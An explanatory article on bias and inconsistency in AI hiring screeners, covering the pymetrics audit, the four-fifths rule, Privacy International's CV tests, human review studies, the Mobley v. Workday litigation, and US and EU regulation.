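Applicants played up to 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in a role from random people in pymetrics' database. Applicants who played more like the staff scored higher, and the model recommended anyone who scored above 0.5. On average, the models did not recommend about 42% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because positions drew an average of 2,404 applications each, more than recruiters could have read.

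The games contain no universities, employers or job titles, so the study can't show how models judge a professional profile. It does show what happens when one vendor screens for many employers, and how an audit can miss the effects. One familiar feature, though, is that the employer's existing staff defined what a good candidate looked like.

### The four-fifths rule

US regulators test for adverse impact with the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign if the difference in rates is also too large to attribute to chance. Suppose a model advances 60% of Black applicants and 80% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.75. With 200 applicants in each group, the difference is 4.4 standard errors, above the usual threshold of 1.96. With 20 in each group, the difference is 1.4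 standard errors, so the same ratio would not count as adverse impact.

Across all positions together, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio is 0.90, which passes easily, and the vendor's own researchers had published a similar result. But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide what happens in them. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, uses the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs. With invented numbers, it could look like this:

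| Position | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Lower rate / higher rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 120 of 200 (60%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 0.75 |
| Finance | 160 of 200 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 280 of 400 (70%) | 280 of 400 (70%) | 1.00 |

Both positions fail the test, against different groups, while the pooled figures look perfect.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each pymetrics position separately, many applications turned out to have gone to positions with adverse impact:

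| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| Group members who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Group's applications that went to them | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| Extra recommendations at the top group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 25.87% is a share of applications, not of applicants as the Stanford summary says, and it does not mean that a model wrongly rejected a quarter of the applications from Black applicants. Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the affected positions. At the rate of the group recommended most often, about 29 more out of every 100 would have received a recommendation.

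The warehouse example also overstates how much the disparities cancelled out, since only 0.5% of positions had adverse impact on White applicants. The pooled figure looked acceptable mainly because it averaged positions with large gaps together with many that had smaller ones.

The researchers expect these results to be underestimates, because only about 40% of the people in the data had stated their race and the analysis left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants. The results appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before using it. In a study that the company funded, outside researchers inspected seven models and confirmed that pymetrics had constrained them in training to avoid adverse impact. A model that passes such a test can still produce a gap among applicants who differ from the people in the training data, so employers need to repeat the test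 on their actual applicants.

### Rejection everywhere

An applicant rejected by one employer may not get a fresh chance at another if the same vendor screens for both. The vendor Pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one set of poor results could affect almost a year of applications. It also used 42 of its models for more than one company, although few people in the data applied to two companies that shared a model.

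To find out whether rejections cluster on the same people, the researchers needed to know how often someone would fail everywhere by chance. If position *j* recommends a share *s*ⱼ of its applicants and the decisions are independent, then

P(no recommendation from *k* positions) = (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) … (1 − *s*ₖ)

If ten employers each independently reject half of their applicants, about one in 1,000 people who apply to all ten will be rejected by all of them. Among people who applied to ten pymetrics positions, 4% were recommended for none, as were 10% of those who applied to four. Bommasani and colleagues used each position's actual rejection rate to calculate the share of applicants who would be rejected everywhere if the decisions were independent. The observed share was higher for every number of applications.

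This clustering may be justified. If the games measure something all these jobs need, good models should agree on who lacks it. The researchers had no data on how well the applicants would have done the work, so they can't tell whether the models are correct or share an error.

They compare their results with Kline and colleagues' field experiment with 108 large firms, where rejections clustered no more than chance would predict, and take the difference as a sign that the pattern may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic screening. The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applications to be about equally appealing. Even employers who agreed completely about what makes a good candidate would have had little basis for rejecting the same applications. Real applicants differ much more, so some clustering would probably appear among them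 even if every recruiter worked alone. A better comparison would follow the same real people through employers that use different vendors.

Applying to more jobs lowers an applicant's risk of being rejected everywhere, but by less than it would if the models' decisions were independent. The researchers had pymetrics score 939 past applicants with 495 of its models, and even the least successful person got recommendations from 52 of them. Nobody applies for every job, so in a more realistic simulation, people applied to positions linked to their own choices through other applicants. They needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A recommendation only gets someone into the pool that a recruiter considers.

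The same risk exists with profiles and résumés. If many employers use the same language model with similar instructions, the model could undervalue the same applicant's career at one employer after another. The pymetrics data can't show how often this happens.

### One CV, several scores

Some résumé screeners have almost the opposite problem, because they rate the same CV differently for identical jobs. The campaign group Privacy International tested two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026 and published the results in July. According to its *Technical Annex* (2026), the group used free trial accounts to create ten identical listings for a legal officer and ten for a technologist. Two staff members each took one role and sent the same CV to all ten listings. They then repeated the exercise with CVs that ChatGPT had written from the job listing.

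On Manatal, identical copies of the technologist's ChatGPT CV scored both 55% and 78%. On Talenteria, the testers set a rule to reject anyone who scored below 6 out of 10. Two of the ten identical legal officers scored below 6 and most of the others scored above it, so the same person's chance of an interview depended partly on luck. The platform also applied the rule unreliably. All ten technologists scored below 6, but it moved only two to the reject folder. Both had scored 2.83, and the platform left others with the same score where they were.

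Other results are harder to explain as random variation. When the testers changed a job on Manatal to require one of the United Nations' official languages, a candidate's score rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications. Talenteria's automated video interviewer scored the same scripted answers anywhere from 4.9 to 6.0. When the expected answer to a question about programming languages was "Java, C++, C#, Python, Javascript", a candidate who knew C++, Python, JavaScript, Rust and SQL got one star out of four and the verdict "No match".

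Both platforms usually scored the ChatGPT CVs higher than the human ones, even though ChatGPT had left bracketed placeholders where a degree should have been. Self-preference might contribute, but ChatGPT had also copied language from the job listing, while the human CVs were deliberately plain. The test can't separate these explanations. The platforms also seem to have given more credit for matching the listing's wording than for any prestige attached to universities and employers, since only the human CVs named them.

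This was a small test with two people's CVs, and the products have changed since. Talenteria (2026) replied that it had moved from OpenAI's GPT-4 generation to GPT-5 models, that it now extracts more specific criteria from each job description, and that recruiters can override the scores. It denied deliberately favouring AI-written CVs and correctly noted that human reviewers can also weigh the same CV differently. But an employer can measure a model's inconsistency in minutes by submitting one CV ten times, and can reduce it by averaging several scores, though averaging would not remove a consistent preference for a certain style or career.

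### Does human review protect applicants?

Talenteria says employers should not base a decision on its scores alone. According to Human Resources Director's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, 80% of organisations that use AI hiring tools say they don't reject anyone without human review. Whether human review helps depends on what the reviewers do when the model is wrong.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 people, who chose candidates for 16 jobs ranging from housekeeper to computer systems analyst. The candidates were equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian men. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI whose racial bias the researchers controlled.

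Without AI recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With moderately biased recommendations, their choices shifted toward whichever group the AI favoured. When the bias was severe, they picked the candidates the AI favoured about 90% of the time, so they removed only a little of the bias.

The effect may be weaker in real hiring than in the experiment. The participants were not recruitment professionals, and because the candidates were equally qualified, following the AI did not mean choosing someone worse. A recruiter might resist more if the model recommended a plainly weaker candidate. But bias is hardest to notice when candidates are equally qualified, since the reviewer can defend either choice.

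In *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters, who generally believed that they had the final say. Yet many used generative AI to define the job's qualifications, write the interview questions or summarise what candidates had said, so AI had already influenced the standards and evidence they used to decide. Some recruiters, especially junior ones, also appeared to be losing the skills they would need to notice a mistake. The sample is small and limited to people who agreed to talk about their use of AI, so the study shows how recruiters can lose control but not how often they do.

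AI can also help people choose better. In two experiments in *Better Together* (2025), finalists chosen with information from an AI interview passed the final interview about 20 percentage points more often than finalists chosen through résumé screening. This result is a good reason to give reviewers more information about candidates, but it doesn't show that reviewers correct a biased recommendation.

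Time is the more basic limit. Reading the 2,404 applications for an average pymetrics position would take 80 hours at two minutes each. Recruiters who save time by reading only the recommended applications can reject people the model overrated, but they won't see qualified applicants it failed to recommend.

On this evidence, human review is a weak safeguard unless the employer designs it to find errors. A reviewer could judge a random sample of applications, including rejected ones, before seeing any scores. The employer could then compare the reviewer's decisions with the model's and investigate any differences. This would reveal some of the model's mistakes, but not a preference the reviewer shares, such as a preference for famous universities.

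### How discrimination law treats a preference for prestige

US federal law prohibits employment discrimination on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, but not on the basis of which university an applicant attended. A preference for prestigious schools becomes a legal problem only if it disadvantages a protected group, and even a strong preference may not do that.

Suppose a model advances 40% of graduates of famous universities and 20% of everyone else. These graduates make up 30% of one group of applicants and 10% of another. The model then advances 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 20% = 26% of the first group and 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 20% = 22% of the second. The impact ratio is 22/26, or about 0.85, so the model passes the four-fifths rule even though graduates of famous universities are twice as likely to advance. With these shares, it would fail only if they were more than about 2.4 times as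 likely to advance as everyone else.

Failing the test can prompt an investigation, but it doesn't make the practice illegal. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer can defend a requirement as related to the job and necessary for the business. Applicants can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less harm. If an employer had trained models with and without university names and found them equally accurate, it would have trouble defending the model that used the names.

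The federal government has become less willing to bring such cases. President Trump's 2025 Executive Order 14281 directs agencies away from claims based on unequal outcomes. The order can't repeal the statute, and applicants can still sue.

### The Workday case

The main American test of these rules is *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday sells recruitment software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleges that its software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers had considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

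In May 2025, Judge Rita Lin provisionally allowed people with age discrimination claims to join a collective action against Workday, and more than 15,000 have done so. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that Lin refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company in June 2026. Morgan (2026) adds in *Lin lets California FEHA claims proceed in Workday Lawsuit* that claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act can go ahead because Workday has its headquarters in the state. Gao and colleagues correctly describe the ruling as requiring Workday to face class-action claims, but Lin has not found that the software discriminated and has not yet decided whether applicants can sue as a class.

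Workday asked the court on 10 November 2026 to refuse class status and to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that it made none of the hiring decisions, that each customer configures the tools differently, and that for most of the 15,000 people there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also says that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. That last point is weaker than it sounds, since most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. A better test would compare how often the two sets of employers turned away each group of applicants. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

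Applicants struggle to use their rights because they usually can't tell whether a model ranked them, as the dispute over who was scored shows. In Britain, the ICO found that most of the privacy notices it reviewed were too general for candidates to learn how employers were using their data or automated decisions.

Even if the plaintiffs won every claim, the ruling would not outlaw a preference for prestigious schools. Evidence about how the tools work could reveal such a preference, but the preference would matter in court only if it caused a disparity by race, sex, age or disability.

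### City and state rules

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers to commission an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio.

The law also gives employers considerable freedom to decide that their tools fall outside it. When a vendor supplies data from many employers, Bommasani and colleagues read the city's guidance to mean that the auditor should merge all of it. An audit of merged data would have given pymetrics its reassuring 0.90. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but state auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. A preference for prestigious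 schools would appear in these audits only through its effect on race or sex ratios, and the employer could keep using the tool whatever the audit found.

California's Civil Rights Council regulations, which took effect on 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. They treat an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, as relevant evidence. They also cover close proxies for a protected trait, so they could apply to a model that marks down graduates of women's colleges, as Amazon's did. A general preference for Stanford over a little-known state university would be much harder to challenge, because it is less closely linked to any one protected trait.

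A broader law that Colorado passed in 2024 was to require developers and employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, including hiring. In 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions, so the original text may not reflect employers' present duties. That text covered discrimination against protected groups and would not have applied to a preference for prestige alone.

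Connecticut's SB 5 took effect on 1 October 2026. Mills reports that it stops employers from defending against a discrimination claim by saying that AI made the decision. But the applicant still needs grounds for a discrimination claim, and a low score for attending an obscure university doesn't provide them.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers will have to manage risks, examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, document the system and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers will have to tell candidates that the system is in use and assign competent people to oversee it. The Act specifically mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, the problem that Wilson and colleagues measured.

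These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, and many accounts still give that date, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment's later date, 2 August 2028, applies to AI built into regulated products.

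The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives applicants some protection. Article 22 restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and Privacy International argues that this could include decisions a recruiter approves without any real input. The article doesn't regulate which qualifications count, so a recruiter who properly reviews each application might still favour prestigious universities as much as the model does.

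The AI Act may do more to expose such a preference. Once its high-risk duties apply, people seriously affected by a decision will be able to ask the employer for the main elements of the decision and the system's role in it. A rejected applicant might learn that the name of their university lowered their score. But EU employment directives do not protect people on the basis of where they studied, so the employer could lawfully keep using this criterion unless it also disadvantaged a protected group without good reason.
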